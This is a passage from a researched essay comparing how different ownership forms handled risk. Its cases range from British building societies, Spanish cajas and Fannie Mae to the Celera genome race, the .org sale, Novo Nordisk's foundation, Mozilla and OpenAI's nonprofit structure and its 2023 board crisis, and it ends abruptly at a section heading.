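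Abbey National and Woolwich were bought well before the crisis and did not collapse. HBOS did need rescuing, but its heaviest losses came from corporate lending, a business it inherited mainly from Bank of Scotland. That leaves Northern Rock and Bradford & Bingley as the clearest failures.

Converted societies did change how they raised money. Before conversion, the typical society got about 75% of its funds from ordinary savers, and within three years this had fallen to 69%. It made up the difference with wholesale funding, large loans that financial institutions can refuse to renew. The typical converted society's return on equity was 26%, compared with 14% at societies that stayed mutual. Directors' pay also rose, and Shiwakoti and colleagues had concluded in earlier work that the prospect of higher pay was a major reason for converting.

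Northern Rock took this strategy furthest. By 2007 it was Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender, according to the UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), and ordinary savers supplied less than a quarter of its funds. Wholesale lenders pulled back that August. On the evening of 13 September the BBC reported that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency help, and the next day its customers began the country's first bank run since Victorian times. The *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* (2008) called the bank's directors "the principal authors" of its difficulties, but also found that the regulator had systematically failed in its duty.

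A building society could not legally have copied Northern Rock's business model. Building societies must raise at least half of their funds from members and keep at least 75% of their lending in loans secured on homes. Conversion to a shareholder-owned bank removed both limits, so the effect of having shareholders is inseparable from the effect of looser rules in the British record. The American evidence is better because mutual and shareholder-owned thrifts followed the same rules.

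The limits also failed to protect some mutuals. Dunfermline, Scotland's largest building society, failed in March 2009 after losing money on loans to commercial property developers, and larger societies had to absorb several others.

### Spain's cajas

Spain's savings banks, the cajas, had no shareholders but still fared badly after 2008, which suggests that shareholders were not the main cause of reckless lending. Representatives of local governments, founders, employees and depositors ran the cajas, and part of the surplus went to social and cultural projects. Santos (2014) reports that they made up about half of the Spanish financial system and argues that the property boom hid serious flaws in how they were governed.

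House prices in Spain more than doubled between 1999 and 2007, and by the end of 2008 lenders had almost €500 billion in outstanding loans to developers and builders, equal to about half of Spain's GDP. Some cajas resisted the boom much better than others. Cuñat and Garicano found in *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?* (2010) that property loans made up 13% of all lending at the most cautious caja and 44% at the least cautious.

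To explain the difference, they collected the CVs of the people who had chaired each caja since 2001. Only a third of the latest chairs had postgraduate education, and half had worked in banking. The table shows how a caja's lending differed with its chair's background, after adjusting for size and the other two traits. On average, about 4% of loans were bad in mid-2009, meaning that the borrower had stopped repaying on time.

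| Chair's background | Property loans, as a share of lending | Bad loans, as a share of lending |
|---|---|---|
| Postgraduate education | 5.9 points lower | 1.0 point lower |
| Banking experience | 6.5 points lower | 1.2 points lower |
| Earlier public office | No clear difference | 0.8 points higher |

Together, the three traits account for a gap of 3 percentage points in bad loans, which is large given that the average is 4%. The result for public office is the weakest, because it disappears when that trait is considered alone.

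Cajas whose chairs had postgraduate education were more profitable in 2006 and had fewer bad loans later. This is evidence against the idea that less qualified chairs made a reasonable bet that turned out badly, since their cajas should then have earned more during the boom. Cajas chaired by former officeholders fit that explanation better, because they earned slightly more before the crash and had more bad loans after it.

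The evidence is mixed on whether politicians on the boards were to blame, as many Spaniards believed. The three Basque cajas had some of the most political boards in the country and some of the safest loans. When Cuñat and Garicano treated those three separately, a higher share of politicians was associated with more bad loans. Founders seem to have helped, since an extra 11 percentage points of board seats for a caja's founders was associated with a bad-loan rate about half a percentage point lower.

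Two Andalusian savings banks illustrate the pattern. An economist with a doctorate had run Unicaja since 1991, and 2.9% of its loans were bad. CajaSur's last three chairs were Catholic priests, and 7.8% of its loans were bad. The Bank of Spain seized CajaSur in 2010.

This evidence consists of correlations among only 30 to 43 cajas, depending on the measure. Well-run cajas may attract well-qualified chairs, or some other strength may explain both the chair's qualifications and the caja's performance. The data also end in July 2009, before the worst losses. Bankia, a merger of seven cajas, needed more than €22 billion of public money. Its chair, Rodrigo Rato, had an MBA and had led the International Monetary Fund, but he took over after the cajas had made most of the bad loans.

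In 2017 a Spanish court convicted Rato and 64 other former directors and executives of Bankia and its largest caja for spending about €12 million on undeclared company credit cards. Despite a ban on dividends, they had taken the kind of perquisites that Glaeser and Shleifer's model predicts.

Spain eventually abandoned the caja model. *Good and Bad Banks?* (García-Cestona and Sagarra, 2014) describes how even the soundest cajas had to become commercial banks, while competitors absorbed the weak ones or the government rescued them. Spain's largest commercial banks mostly survived, but they had shareholders who could supply new capital, and many also earned money abroad, so their survival does not prove that shareholders made them prudent.

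The cajas and the American mutuals both lacked shareholders, yet their records were nearly opposite. Having no shareholders removes one reason to gamble, but it does not ensure that the people in charge understand credit, and it leaves room for other motives, such as pleasing local builders.

### Private owners with a public mission

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had both shareholders and a public purpose. They buy home loans from American lenders, which gives the lenders money for new ones, and promise investors that the loans will be repaid. Congress set up Fannie as a government agency in 1938 and turned it into a shareholder-owned company in 1968. It created Freddie in 1970, and Freddie's shares began trading publicly in 1989. Their charters required them to support the mortgage market, including for people on modest incomes.

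By law, the government did not guarantee the debts of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but investors assumed it would rescue the companies and lent to them at low interest rates. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2001 that much of this benefit reached home buyers through lower mortgage rates, but that the two companies kept a substantial part of it.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac needed only 45 cents of capital for every $100 of mortgages they guaranteed for other investors, so losses of half of one per cent could wipe out that capital. Their regulator was weak, and they spent $164 million on lobbying between 1999 and 2008. In 2006 the regulator reported that Fannie Mae's executives had manipulated the company's earnings to trigger their own bonuses.

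Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought riskier loans when Wall Street firms began taking their business around 2004. The government took control of both companies in September 2008 and put in nearly $190 billion over the next four years, though the companies later paid the Treasury more than that in dividends.

People still disagree about whether Fannie and Freddie's mission or their profit motive caused the damage. Peter Wallison, a dissenting member of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, blamed government housing policy, including targets for lending to poorer borrowers. The commission's majority concluded in 2011 that those targets had contributed only marginally, and that the companies had mainly pursued market share and profit. It also found that, among borrowers with weak credit scores, 6.2% of those with Fannie or Freddie loans were seriously behind on payments at the end of 2008,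 compared with 28.3% of those whose loans Wall Street had packaged into securities. The mixed form was therefore safer than its purely private competitors, but it had far too little capital to survive a national fall in house prices.

### Microfinance

Microfinance institutions make very small loans to poor people, often women running tiny businesses. Many began as charities and became companies to raise money for growth. Compartamos, in Mexico, started as a nonprofit in 1990 and moved its lending into a for-profit company in 2000. It had about 60,000 borrowers then and more than 600,000 by the end of 2006.

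In April 2007 the owners of Compartamos, a microfinance lender that began as a nonprofit, sold about 30% of its shares for roughly $450 million. They had originally invested about $6 million, and grants had supported the early work. Borrowers were paying more than 80% a year in interest. Muhammad Yunus, who founded Bangladesh's Grameen Bank, accused Compartamos of behaving like the moneylenders that microfinance was meant to replace. Its defenders answered that high profits would attract competitors, and that most of the gains would go to public purposes because nonprofits and public bodies owned about two-thirds of the company. But managers and other private investors owned the rest and made fortunes, and conversions like this can make donors wary of the nonprofit form.

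Manuela Angelucci, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2015) studied an expansion of Compartamos's expensive loans into parts of northern Mexico that they had chosen at random. They found modest benefits and little sign of the harm that critics had feared, but not the transformation in people's lives that early supporters had promised.

India's crisis was more severe. SKS, another former nonprofit, sold shares to the public in August 2010 after growing very fast in the state of Andhra Pradesh, where many households had loans from several lenders at once. Reports linked aggressive debt collection to suicides. In October the state government imposed rules that nearly halted collection, and most borrowers stopped repaying. The state was not neutral, because it also ran a competing lending programme.

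Emily Breza and Cynthia Kinnan (2021) found that lenders with heavy losses in Andhra Pradesh had to cut lending elsewhere in India, and that wages and household spending fell in the districts that depended on those lenders. A rule written in haste to protect borrowers therefore hurt poor people in places with no repayment crisis. The Reserve Bank of India issued national rules in 2011 that capped interest rates and limited how many companies could lend to one borrower.

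In *Microfinance Meets the Market* (2009), Robert Cull, Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch compared 346 institutions and found that nonprofits and banks served different borrowers. Women made up 85% of borrowers at the typical nonprofit and about half at the typical microfinance bank, which made loans several times as large. The nonprofits charged more, about 25% a year after inflation against 13% at the banks, because a small loan costs nearly as much to manage as a large one. A lender's interest rate is therefore a misleading measure of its commitment to a social mission.

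In a later study, the same economists looked at the effects of close government supervision, which is expensive for these lenders. Profit-oriented lenders kept up their profits by making larger loans and lending less to women. Those that relied more on donations and subsidised funding accepted lower profits and kept serving the same people. This is some of the clearest evidence that a guardrail can have different effects on organisations with different aims.

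### The guardrails and how they failed

Financial rules have sometimes caused the trouble they were meant to prevent. American regulators long required thrifts to make fixed-rate home loans, which seemed safe. When interest rates rose sharply in the early 1980s, thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on old mortgages, and many became insolvent.

The government then loosened the rules in the hope that thrifts would grow out of their losses. *The Failure and Survival of Thrifts* reports that regulators had cut required net worth to 3% of liabilities by January 1982, from 5% not long before, and adopted accounting rules that made weak thrifts look stronger. Thrifts could also now invest directly in property. In terms of the earlier example, regulators gave owners with almost nothing at stake a wider choice of gambles. A second, larger wave of failures began in 1985.

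The best evidence that outside limits can curb risk-taking comes from the end of that crisis. Until 1989, the deposit insurer for thrifts often used public money to keep failed ones open. Its replacement could only sell or close them. Sharma's *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard* compares how shareholder-owned and mutual thrifts responded. Shareholder-owned thrifts moved money into safer securities and cut back on loans for apartment buildings, though their construction lending rose slightly. Mutuals, which had been taking few big risks, barely changed. Sharma estimates that if rescues had still been possible, shareholder-owned thrifts would have lent another $2.14 billion and held $4.5 billion less in securities. Other rules also tightened in 1989, so the comparison is reliable only if those rules affected both types of thrift equally.

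By 2008 each of the main guardrails had a serious gap:

| Guardrail | Purpose | Gap before 2008 | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital rules | Make owners bear losses | Minimum common equity of only 2% of assets, weighted by risk | International rules of 2010 raised this to 7%, including a buffer |
| Deposit insurance | Stop savers from running | Britain insured only part of most savings | Full cover up to a limit, from October 2007 |
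| Supervision | Catch problems early | Regulators of Northern Rock and of many US thrifts acted too late | Britain and the US abolished both agencies |
| Orderly closure | Let a lender fail without wider damage | No special procedure for British banks or the largest US financial groups | New laws in Britain (2009) and the US (2010) |

All four gaps were present at Northern Rock. In June 2007 the regulator allowed the bank to use its own risk models to calculate the capital it needed, and in July the bank announced a 30% increase in its dividend. If the bank had failed, a customer with £35,000 in savings would have got back only £31,700, so it was sensible to join the queue to withdraw money. The government had no good way to close the bank, and it stopped the run only by guaranteeing the deposits.

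Failure rates can be a misleading measure of a regulator, however. Thrifts supervised by the Office of Thrift Supervision, the American agency that Congress abolished, failed at a rate of 7.2%, compared with 2.8% for other thrifts. Balla and colleagues found that this difference disappeared after they adjusted for the thrifts' characteristics and local conditions. The agency's thrifts may have failed more often because they were riskier, not because it supervised them worse, although critics could reply that it should have stopped them from becoming so risky.

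Two banking crises tested the newer rules in March 2023. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank, in California, withdrew $42 billion in one day and asked for another $100 billion the next morning. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but had not forced it to fix them, and that looser rules adopted after 2018 for banks of its size had made it harder to do so. The government protected every depositor, insured or not, while the shareholders lost their money. That same month, Credit Suisse came close to collapse even though it met its capital requirements. The Swiss government arranged a sale to its rival UBS, with public support, instead of using the closure plan that regulators had spent years preparing.

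Most of these protections followed a disaster. Congress created federal deposit insurance in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed, and Britain passed its bank-closure law a year after nationalising Northern Rock. Governments could repair much of the damage with money, which may not be possible with every technology. The rules tend to weaken as memories fade. In November 2025 American regulators relaxed a capital requirement imposed on the largest banks after the 2008 crisis.

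## Technology cases: the human genome, the .org registry and foundation-owned companies

In May 1998 a new American company, Celera, formed to read the entire human genetic code within three years. The Human Genome Project, funded by governments and a British charity, had been doing the same job since 1990 and expected to finish in 2005. The two competed directly, so the case gives some evidence about which was faster. It also gives unusually good evidence about how much a company's restrictions on its discoveries hindered everyone else.

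### The race to read the genome

The human genome is about three billion chemical letters long, and the machines of the 1990s could read only a few hundred letters at a time. Both teams therefore broke DNA into random fragments, read them, and used computers to join them where they overlapped. The public project first divided the genome into large pieces whose positions it had mapped. Celera skipped the mapping and broke up the whole genome at once, which was quicker but made repetitive stretches harder to assemble correctly. Celera's head, Craig Venter, had shown in 1995 that this method worked on a bacterium, when he was running a nonprofit institute.

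After Celera's announcement, the public project moved its target completion date up to 2003 and promised a rough draft sooner (Williams 2010, *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*). Both teams published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped, leaving its sequence incomplete, while the public project continued until April 2003.

Celera's reputation for low cost comes from a poor comparison between its roughly $300 million and the Human Genome Project's $2.7 billion, which covers more than a decade of mapping, new technology and work on other species. The US National Human Genome Research Institute later put the cost of the public draft alone at about $300 million. Celera also used the public project's data, which it could download for free.

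Celera probably deserves credit for part of the two years the public project saved, though nobody can say how much. Williams notes that many observers credited Celera with the faster schedule. Sequencing machines were improving anyway, which would have saved some time. But two of the project's leading scientists, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had proposed a faster, rougher approach in the mid-1990s, and the project had not adopted it. That suggests the project could have moved faster before 1998 but had too little reason to.

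Within days of Celera's announcement, the Wellcome Trust, the charity that paid for most of the British work, more than doubled its commitment, to £205 million. Government agencies paid for most of the rest of the project, so the project's slower start is better evidence about public research programmes than about nonprofits.

### What Celera's restrictions cost

In 1996 the heads of the largest public laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post new sequences online within 24 hours. The previous American policy had allowed six months. Laboratories that broke the Bermuda rules could expect funders to hold it against them when they next applied for a grant.

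Celera had to earn money from its data. Anyone could look at its 2001 draft of the genome, and academics could use it in their publications, but users had to agree not to pass it on or use it commercially. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data also needed a licence. Customers knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003, but they paid because, according to Venter, they "didn't want to wait for it".

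Williams used this arrangement to measure how much the restrictions held back later research. Of the 27,882 genes in her data, 1,682 were available only from Celera until the public project sequenced them in 2002 or 2003. She compared them with 2,851 genes that the public project had released in 2001.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Public genes from 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
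| At least a tentative link to a disease or other trait | 40% | 56% |
| Well-established link to a disease or other trait | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

The raw gap exaggerates the effect because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, such as the one behind Huntington's disease. That left Celera with less promising genes on average. When Williams adjusted for each gene's location in the genome and the earlier research on it, the gap in diagnostic tests fell from 2.3 percentage points to 1.3.

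She also followed the same genes over time. Researchers published about 0.11 more papers a year on a gene once Celera's restrictions ended, compared with an average of 0.24 papers a year across all genes. Because this compares each gene with itself, the increase can't be explained by some genes having always been less promising.

The most convincing comparison uses only Celera's genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier research on a gene did not predict which year it was released. Scientists were soon publishing about both groups at the same rate. But several years later, the genes released in 2003 still had fewer known links to diseases and other traits, so research lost during the extra year of restrictions may not have been made up.

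Williams estimates an overall reduction in research and products of 20 to 30%. Her estimates for individual outcomes range from about 12% to 45% of the average.

The effect is surprisingly large given that the restrictions were so brief and academics were largely exempt. Williams suggests several reasons. To get a licence, a company with an idea for a genetic test had to describe it to Celera, which developed tests of its own. If the company developed the test before seeking a licence, Celera could demand a high price because the company had already spent the money. Academics were unsure what the terms allowed, and one told Williams she did not know whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

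Researchers may have worked on other genes instead, in which case science as a whole lost less research than was lost on Celera's genes. Williams also compares what happened with a world in which Celera gave its genes away, rather than one in which Celera never existed. Without the company, scientists would have had to wait for the public project to reach those genes, so Celera could have advanced research overall even though its restrictions held some of it back. Williams points out that a government could have secured both early sequencing and open access by paying Celera a lump sum to release the data.

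The genome race became famous partly because it was so close. Few industries have a public competitor that can give away the same product two years later. Celera's restrictions ended on schedule only because the public project kept going; otherwise, the company could have charged for those genes for much longer.

### A nonprofit tries to sell .org

Every internet ending, such as .com or .org, has a registry that keeps the master list of addresses and collects a yearly fee for each one. In 2002 the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes access to the internet, won a competition to run .org. It set up another nonprofit, the Public Interest Registry, to do the work. By 2019 the registry managed more than 10 million addresses, many of them belonging to charities.

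On 13 November 2019 the Internet Society announced that it would sell the .org registry to Ethos Capital, a new private-equity firm. The price was $1.135 billion, according to Digital Watch's *The .org controversy*. The registry would become a for-profit company and take on a $360 million loan to help pay for its own purchase.

Sullivan (2019), the Internet Society's chief executive, argued in *The Internet Society & Public Interest Registry* that the sale would give the Society more stable and varied income, and that the registry would keep .org reasonably priced. The argument about income was serious, because the Society relied heavily on the registry, which had given it about $48 million in 2018. An endowment of $1.135 billion that paid out 4 or 5% a year would provide $45–57 million, and the Society would not have to depend on one business.

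Sullivan also called it a misconception that .org was only for nonprofits, according to CircleID's *Internet Society CEO Responds to Concerns Raised Over the .ORG Sale* (2019). One of the registry's directors wrote in CircleID (2020) that they had approved the sale unanimously. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, supported it too.

Opponents objected to the secrecy as well as the buyer. The digital-rights group Access Now complained that the Society had consulted none of the groups that relied on .org, and that a former head of ICANN, the body that had to approve the sale, was advising Ethos. Marc Rotenberg, a former chair of the registry, called the secrecy "a failure of process", according to EPIC's *ICANN Delays .ORG Sale After California Attorney General Objects* (2020). More than 800 nonprofits, including the Girl Scouts and the American Bible Society, signed a letter against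 the deal.

Simple arithmetic shows why they worried about prices. If the loan cost 7% a year, or about $25 million, and the registry's surplus stayed near $48 million, $23 million would be left for investors who had put in about $775 million, a return of only 3% before tax. The new owners would have needed much more revenue. They promised to limit price rises until June 2027, but their formula allowed an average of 10% a year, which would more than double the price over eight years. They also offered a council with a veto over changes to the registry's policies on censorship and users' data, though the registry's board would have had to approve the council's members.

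### Who stopped the sale

The nondistribution constraint did not prevent the sale, because the money would have gone to the Society's work. The directors of both nonprofits wanted it, and the charities that used .org had no vote. A Pennsylvania court would have had to approve the registry's conversion to a for-profit, but it had not yet ruled.

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), another nonprofit, held the veto. ICANN coordinates the internet's address system, and its contract with the registry required ICANN's written consent to any change of control. It could not withhold that consent unreasonably.

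ICANN is a California charity, which gave the state's attorney general grounds to intervene. Becerra (2020), in *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement*, told ICANN that it "must exercise its authority to withhold approval". He cited his power to make charities follow their founding documents, which in ICANN's case committed it to the public interest. He warned that the registry would have to repay its loan within five years, that Ethos had not identified the new services that would bring in the money, and that private-equity firms answer only to their investors. He also promised to take "whatever action necessary" to protect nonprofits. Domain Name Wire observed that ICANN had to worry about action against it beyond this one deal.

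ICANN's board refused consent on 30 April 2020, two weeks after the attorney general's letter. The board objected in ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) that the loan benefited the sellers and investors but not the registry. It was also unwilling to take over holding the registry to its promises, which the registry's nonprofit structure had done until then. The board described the letter as one factor that did not settle the matter alone, though ignoring it would have been risky.

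The Society complained that ICANN had "acted as a regulatory body it was never meant to be", Digital Watch reported. Ethos called the decision a dangerous precedent, according to *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout* (Murphy, 2020). The parties then cancelled the deal and did not appeal, the registry's chief executive announced in *Continued Stability for .ORG*.

A clause in ICANN's contract and a state official who happened to have authority over ICANN therefore protected .org's users. If ICANN had been based in a country without such an official, the outcome might have been different. ICANN had been less protective in 2019, when it removed the limits on .org prices even though more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change and only six supported it.

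Nobody can know how Ethos would have run the registry, so the refusal does not prove that the sale would have done harm. The case is also unusual because those affected were charities with campaigning experience and allies in Congress. A nonprofit that sold something less visible would probably meet much less resistance.

### How a foundation controls a company

A company owned by a foundation is meant to be safe from this kind of sale. *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023) describes such foundations as having no owners or members. The founders give away their shares irrevocably.

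The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark owns a little over a quarter of the shares in Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, but controls the company with more than 70% of the votes (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025). The company's class A shares carry ten times as many votes as its class B shares, and the foundation holds all the class A shares through its investment company, Novo Holdings. If a company with this structure has 25 A shares and 75 B shares, the A shares have 250 of the 325 votes, or 77%. Outside investors can therefore supply most of the money without being able to outvote the foundation.

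### Do foundation-owned companies last longer?

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012. It estimated that 30% of the foundation-owned companies survived beyond 40 years, against 10% of the rest. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* quotes Thomsen as saying that industrial foundations live five times as long as other companies, which is more than those estimates support.

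Even the threefold difference probably overstates how much foundations help companies survive. Founders usually give a foundation a company that is already doing well. Suppose 50 of 100 new companies close within 20 years, and the owners of ten survivors then give their companies to foundations. All ten foundation-owned companies have lasted at least 20 years, but they did so before the foundations owned them. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the gap.

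Their other results depend heavily on the comparison group. In a given year, foundation-owned companies were less likely to close or merge than other companies, but not clearly less likely than family-owned ones. They also relied less on debt. Equity, funding that a company does not owe to lenders, was 11 percentage points higher as a share of assets than at other companies of similar size and profitability, and six points higher than at family-owned ones. The extra equity should help a company through bad years.

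The evidence on investment is weaker. Foundation-owned companies averaged 0.48 on a 0-to-1 scale that combines nine signs of long-term thinking, while other companies averaged 0.46. Foundation-owned companies scored higher on the investment part of the scale than companies in general, but no higher than family-owned ones. Many of the companies did not report their research spending.

Thomsen and colleagues adjusted for profitability, so their study does not show whether foundation-owned companies earn more. Thomsen and Caspar Rose had found in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004) that foundation-owned companies on the Danish stock exchange did no worse than others. That counts against the prediction that managers become wasteful without profit-seeking owners.

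Nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped fund the 2018 study. The researchers left this out of the original article and added it in a 2019 correction. The funders had an obvious interest in the findings, though that does not make the findings wrong.

### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces a board

Novo Nordisk lost ground to its American competitor Eli Lilly in 2025, and its share price fell sharply. The company had already replaced its chief executive when the foundation asked for a much larger change to the board than the directors wanted. On 21 October the foundation and the board announced that they could not agree. Novo Nordisk (2025) said the board was calling a shareholders' meeting because the foundation held a majority of the votes. The chair, the vice chair and five independent directors would leave.

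At the meeting on 14 November, shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen as the new chair. He already chaired the foundation and had been the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016 (Asianet Newsable). The foundation's votes made the result certain. One observer with nearly 20 years' experience told Fortune (2025) that he could not recall such a large shake-up at once.

The foundation replaced most of the board within four weeks of the public announcement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nonprofits are slow to act. It is consistent with a finding by Thomsen and colleagues that managers of foundation-owned companies were more likely than managers of family-owned ones to leave after a loss. Novo Nordisk was still profitable, but its growth had slowed.

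The foundation's aims in this episode were commercial. In its statement, it spoke of supporting the new management and regaining the company's "growth momentum", and it did not accuse the old board of neglecting patients. The foundation depends on the company's success to fund its grants, so it had good reason to want growth. But the episode does not show whether the foundation would give up profit to prevent harm to outsiders.

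It also put one man in charge of both boards. Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen found in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021) that Danish foundation-owned companies tended to perform better when their foundations kept more distance from them, for instance by having different people on the two boards. Sørensen limited the overlap by giving up the chair of Novo Holdings and planning to lead the company for only two or three years, but nobody outside the foundation can vote him out if he stays longer.

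Novo Nordisk is not a typical foundation-owned company. It had 78,000 employees, while the average company in the Danish study had about 800. It became known worldwide because it made one of the most successful drugs in history, and its boardroom dispute drew attention because so much money was at stake.

### Mozilla and its main customer

The Mozilla Foundation, an American nonprofit, owns the company that makes the web browser Firefox. The company has no outside shareholders, but it depends on Google, which pays to be the browser's default search engine. Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified in May 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90% of the company's revenue, and that about 85% of that came from Google. Roughly three-quarters of the company's revenue therefore came from Google. Google also makes Chrome, the browser that took most of Firefox's users.

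OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for money and computing power raised a similar worry. A nonprofit may avoid decisions that would drive away such a commercial partner, even though the partner has no board seat or formal control.

Mozilla has kept some independence from Google. In 2014 it made Yahoo the default search engine for its American users, and it returned to Google three years later. In 2019 Firefox began blocking many advertising trackers by default, including some of Google's.

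Mozilla's dependence on Google became most awkward when the US government tried to restrain Google. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, and the government proposed banning the payments that made Google the default search engine in browsers. Muhlheim testified that losing the money could force Mozilla to cut spending on Firefox, which would drive away users and reduce its income further. A nonprofit founded to keep the web open was therefore arguing against a remedy for a monopoly because it relied on the monopolist's money. Muhlheim may have been right about the consequences, since the ban could have weakened one of the few browsers not built on Google's technology.

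In September 2025 the judge barred Google from making its search deals exclusive but let it keep paying for default placement, partly because banning the payments would harm companies like Mozilla. Firefox had enough users for Google to want to pay for access to them, but most nonprofit software projects never attract a sponsor of that size, and many that run out of money close without anyone studying why.

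## OpenAI: a nonprofit that came to control a large company

Like Mozilla, OpenAI has a nonprofit that controls a company, but OpenAI's company is much larger. Investors valued it at $852 billion in 2026, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). Lawsuits have made many of OpenAI's early documents public, so there is an unusually detailed record of what can happen when a nonprofit needs more money than donors will give.

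### A laboratory without shareholders

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its founders, who included Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk, wanted to develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*. Altman said in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit so that it would never make decisions to benefit shareholders.

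OpenAI's legal commitments were looser than that. In a court brief, OpenAI (2025) quotes two versions of its certificate of incorporation. Under the 2015 version, its purpose was to fund AI research, development and distribution, and it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In April 2020, OpenAI replaced "open source" with "distribute" and changed its purpose to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Both versions included the words "when applicable", which left the directors to decide when the promise applied.

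OpenAI announced at its launch that donors had committed $1 billion. In an email that OpenAI later published, Musk had urged his co-founders to name that figure to avoid sounding hopeless compared with Google, and had offered to cover whatever others did not give.

Donors gave about 13% of the pledge. OpenAI's tax filings show $133.2 million in contributions between 2016 and 2020, and OpenAI later put the cash total at $137 million. Google and Microsoft each added at least $50 million in computing credits and discounts, and Amazon added $1.8 million. Including those, the total was only about $240 million.

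Estimates of Musk's share vary more. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he claimed in 2023 to have donated $100 million. The figure at his trial was $38 million. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* gives $44 million. OpenAI says he gave less than a third of the cash, or under $46 million, which fits both lower figures. He also paid rent on an office for OpenAI, which may explain the difference between those two figures.

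### A company inside a charity

By 2017 the founders had concluded that donations could not pay for the computing power they needed, and they discussed adding a for-profit company. Musk took part in those talks, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk seeks up to $134B from OpenAI and Microsoft* quotes him saying it was important to explain the change without losing the "moral high ground". The founders could not agree on who would control the company, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

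In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm that could sell stakes to investors and give stakes to employees. The nonprofit's board kept control of it. The partnership agreement put the charitable purpose ahead of profit, and OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

OpenAI also imposed a profit cap, a contractual ceiling on what investors or employees could earn from the company. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later ones. Someone who invested $10 million could collect up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to let the caps rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double them in about four years.

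Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and another $10 billion in early 2023. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that much of this money was probably credits for Microsoft's cloud computing. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, and OpenAI promised that licences for AGI would benefit the nonprofit and humanity, not investors. But Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

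### Two objections to profit caps

The caps were supposed to weaken the temptation to put profit ahead of safety. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Gad Weiss gives two reasons to doubt that they do.

One objection to a profit cap is that it affects only investors who care mainly about the profits it limits. Large technology firms often invest to get early access to new technology, find talented staff or create customers for their own products. Microsoft could earn money by renting servers to OpenAI and selling products built on OpenAI's models, and none of that income counted towards the cap. The objection is weaker for employees, since most have no such side business.

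Weiss also argues that capping owners' returns makes them too cautious about money. Suppose a company can release a product now and make $80 for certain. It could instead spend two years making the product safer, with an equal chance of ending up with $40 or $200. Waiting is worth $120 on average. But if a cap limits the owners to $100, waiting would give them either $40 or $100, an average of $70, so they would rather take the $80 now.

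The effect reverses if rushing is the riskier choice. Suppose a rushed release has an equal chance of making nothing or $200, while a careful one is certain to make $80. Uncapped owners expect an average of $100 from rushing and may choose it. Owners capped at $100 expect only $50 from rushing, so they prefer to be careful. Whether a cap helps therefore depends on which approach has the larger and less certain payoff, and in a race to build AGI that could easily be rushing.

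A cap of 100 times the investment is so high that it would rarely influence decisions in the early years. But it determines who gets the money if the company becomes enormously profitable, which became important when OpenAI removed the caps.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. Their only public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to both men and to any colleagues who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Late on Tuesday, the directors agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

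In law, the directors were in a very strong position, since no shareholder could remove or sue them. Their practical position was much weaker.

| | Power in law | Power in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit board | Could dismiss the chief executive and direct the company | Depended on others for money, servers and staff |
| Employees | Had no vote | Could leave together for a rival that wanted them |
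| Microsoft | Had no board seat and no vote | Supplied the servers and could hire the staff |
| Attorneys general | Could sue if directors neglected the charity's purpose | Could do little within five days |

The threat to leave also undermined the reason for having a veto. The employees' letter claimed the directors had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A nonprofit that thinks its product is dangerous could defend that position, but the staff would have continued the same work at Microsoft, a for-profit company where the nonprofit's directors had no say.

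### Why the board lost
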